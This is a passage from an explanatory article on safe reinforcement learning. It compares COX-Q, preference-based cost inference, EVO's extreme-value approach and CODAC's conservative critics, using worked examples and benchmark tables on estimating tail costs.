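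Two rules limit the risk. If the predicted mean cost already exceeds the limit, the agent looks for a change of action that shouldn't lower the reward or raise the cost. For example, suppose an action consists of two motor forces. Reward rises fastest in the direction (3, 1), cost falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1), and λ is 0.5. The usual combination is (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5), which would still raise the cost slightly. COX-Q removes the part that conflicts with the cost direction and moves along (2, 2) instead. (This assumes that the policy's randomness is the same in both forces.)

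The second rule limits the size of the change. Suppose the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10, and cost rises by 0.5 for each unit of change. The agent can then move at most 4 units. The agent also reduces its maximum step when recent costs exceed the limit. The researchers acknowledge that both rules rely on the critic. If the critic predicted 2 instead of 8, the agent could move up to 16 units.

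### What the COX-Q experiments found

The first benchmark has four simulated robots that must run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the limit costs 1. Over ten seeds, COX-Q learned quickly, kept its training costs near or below the limit, and soon had almost no cost in tests. Removing the exploration method left the reward higher than that of the competing agents, so the critics account for much of the gain. (The paper gives the cost limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix.)

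The second benchmark has five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, again using ten seeds. COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other agents, and clearly more on the three hardest tasks. Early in training, its cost predictions were too low and it exceeded the limit, but the bias gradually approached zero. Truncation was off, so dropping quantiles can't explain why the bias shrank.

In the navigation tasks that Li and colleagues used to test each component, COX-Q performed about the same whether it used its own exploration method, ORAC's, or neither. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions less than 10% of the time early in training. They conclude that underestimation of costs, not exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They suggest replaying informative transitions more often to improve the cost critic.

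The third benchmark is a driving simulator in which the other vehicles react to the agent. Li and colleagues trained each agent with a single random seed and tested it on 2,000 episodes per scenario. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. In the table, CPPOPID is an on-policy agent, SACLag is soft actor-critic with a multiplier, and CAL is the agent from Wu and colleagues. TQC-ORAC combines pooled quantile critics with ORAC's exploration.

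| Scenario and result | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection: collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection: timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction: collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction: timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| Unsafe events in training, all three | 14,179 | 5,290 | 3,958 | 10,641 | 4,582 |

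COX-Q and TQC-ORAC had almost the same number of collisions when overtaking, but TQC-ORAC timed out in 44% of episodes. In the rest, it collided 8.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. At the intersection and the T-junction, the differences in their collisions are small enough to be chance. The results also can't show how much each agent would vary if it were retrained. CAL had fewer unsafe events during training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, although it had more collisions in tests.

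None of the agents came close to the cost limit. An unsafe event costs 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, which works out to about one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q's rate was about 7 times higher than the limit allows at the intersection and 52 times higher when overtaking. Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that the agent would often have to resolve conflicts between reward and cost. They blame the poor overtaking results partly on the simulator, where other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

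### When the cost signal itself hides the tail

Sometimes the costs are already too low when they reach the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* studies agents that learn a cost function from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. The usual approach, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two predicted costs into the probability that a person prefers one run to the other. People also label each run as safe or unsafe.

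These labels give little information about how bad the worst runs are. Suppose the limit is 20 and four runs cost 10, 10, 10 and 80. The average is 27.5, so the policy breaks the limit. A model could rank and label all four runs correctly by assigning them costs of −1, −1, −1 and 1, where zero marks the limit. These average −0.5, so the policy appears safe.

Such lopsided costs may be common, because one failure often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be close to more hazards. The paper's remedy is a "dead zone", which trains the model to put unsafe runs above a positive margin instead of just above zero. The table shows the average true cost over five seeds for agents that used the real costs, the standard model or the dead zone.

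| Task | Limit | Real costs | Standard model | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The dead zone also brought the learned cost distribution closer to the true one, reducing the 2-Wasserstein distance from 42.7 to 16.8 on the first task. But a poor match doesn't always make an agent reckless. Another method, RLSF, had a distance of 68.1 on the same task, yet its agent was too cautious, with a true cost of 8.2. The margin worked best at 1, while a margin of 2 made the agent too cautious.

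### Modelling the far tail separately

An agent sees too few extreme costs to learn the far tail directly, but it can fit a curve to the high costs it has seen and extend that curve. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events. For many distributions, the amount x by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

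P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. (This ξ is unrelated to the constant in MICE.) Their agent, EVO, uses the average cost as its threshold. It fits the curve to the costs above the threshold, reads off a high quantile of the excess and requires

average cost + quantile of the excess ≤ d.

For example, suppose the average cost is 5, 40% of runs exceed it, and σ is 10. To find the cost that only 10% of runs exceed, the agent needs the quantile at level 0.75 of the excess. With ξ = 0.2, this quantile is 16, and adding the average gives a cost of 21. With ξ = 0.5, the cost is 25. ξ matters much more for rarer, higher costs. The cost that only 1% of runs exceed is 60 with ξ = 0.2 and 111 with ξ = 0.5.

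The theory assumes that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the threshold is very high. EVO violates these assumptions to some extent, because its policy keeps changing and its threshold is only an average. Gao and colleagues note that the curve may fit poorly when extreme costs are only slightly higher than normal ones. The curve also can't describe an all-or-nothing accident. Under policy B from the first section, every cost above the average of 20 is exactly 200, so there is no smooth tail to fit.

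To get more extreme samples, EVO reuses runs from older policies and multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This preserves the average but can distort the tail. Suppose the new policy is half as likely to take an action that leads to a cost of 200. The rule halves the cost to 100, when it should keep the cost at 200 and halve its frequency.

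Gao and colleagues also prove that their estimate varies less than an ordinary quantile estimate from the same number of samples. The comparison does not include the sampling error in the average cost, which EVO must also estimate.

In tests on eight tasks with six seeds, EVO met the cost limit of 25 and generally earned competitive rewards. It scored highest on seven tasks by the paper's own measure, the average return divided by the share of training episodes that broke the limit. Fitting the curve took 7 to 9 seconds in about 12 hours of training. EVO satisfied the constraint with as few as 20 samples on the tasks tested, but this doesn't mean that it estimated the tail accurately, because adding any positive quantity to the average cost also creates a safety margin.

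### How many runs does the worst 1% take?

A sample of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing none of the worst 1% of outcomes. When it contains none, any estimate of that tail depends on the assumed curve. Without an assumed curve, an agent needs far more runs, and the number depends on the shape of the tail. The following calculations give the number of independent runs, all under the same policy, for which the standard error of CVaR at level 0.01 is 10% of the true CVaR.

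| Cost per run | Average cost | CVaR at level 0.01 | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 10 | 56 | 630 |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.4 | 10 | 143 | 12,000 |
| 200 in one run out of 200, otherwise 0 | 1 | 100 | 20,000 |

In the exponential case, only about six of the 630 runs belong to the worst 1%. Heavy-tailed costs take more data to estimate because a few huge costs can dominate the result. At 1,000 steps per run, 12,000 runs take 12 million steps, more than the 10 million for which Gao and colleagues trained each EVO agent. The policy also changed throughout that training.

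Even just showing that accidents are rare takes many runs. If the true accident rate is 1%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in 300 runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without an accident.

A critic can sometimes do better than these figures because it combines experience from different runs. If many routes lead to the same junction, the critic can learn the danger there once and use it in its estimates for every route. But it still needs enough visits to the junction, and the benefit disappears if it wrongly treats two different junctions as the same.

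### A good fit says nothing about unvisited states

Suppose a warehouse robot has driven the left-hand aisle 100,000 times, and its critic predicts the distribution of costs there almost perfectly. The robot has never entered the right-hand aisle, which has a hole in the floor. The two aisles look alike, so the critic predicts similar costs for both, and its prediction for the right-hand aisle is too low. The loss doesn't reveal this error because it covers only stored transitions, and more data from the left-hand aisle won't correct it. The narrow predicted distribution might look like confidence about the right-hand aisle, but it describes only the randomness the robot has already seen.

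An ensemble of critics can give a warning if its members' predictions for the right-hand aisle differ, but five critics can also make the same wrong prediction. Li and colleagues name this as the main limitation of COX-Q, whose critics all learn from the same pooled targets and so may make predictions that are too similar for unfamiliar actions. They suggest adding a different fixed random function to each critic, which would keep the predictions different where there is little data.

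The difficulty is greatest when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) introduces CODAC, a method that lowers the predicted returns of actions that are rare in the data. Each update shifts every quantile of an action's return distribution down by the same amount, and the shift is larger for rarer actions. For a cost critic, the same idea would shift the quantiles up.

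Bootstrapping adds these shifts together. If the shift were 0.1 for every state and action and γ were 0.99, the predicted returns would settle 10 below the unpenalised ones. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani prove that, with a suitable penalty, every learned quantile lies below the true one, so the learned mean and CVaR of the return are also too low. In experiments, CODAC learned to navigate cautiously from a risk-neutral agent's data.

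The proof assumes a finite number of states and no neural network. It also assumes that the dataset includes every action in each state it covers, and that the true return distributions are smooth, with no gaps. All-or-nothing accidents violate the last condition. If ten recorded runs of an action happened to be safe, shifting every cost quantile up by 5 would give a CVaR of 5 at any level, even if the action sometimes costs 200. The shift would have to be as large as the unseen accident's effect on the CVaR, which can't be estimated from the data.

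Penalising the whole distribution can also reduce performance when only the average matters. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested CODAC's penalty in an agent that learns to schedule jobs from a fixed dataset, and measured how far its schedules fell short as an average gap. The best setting of the penalty increased this gap by 1.59% compared with a penalty on the mean alone. Other moderate settings increased it by 2.00% to 5.30%, and the strongest penalty also made training unstable. The paper suggests that the extra caution made it harder for the agent to combine good decisions from different recorded schedules.
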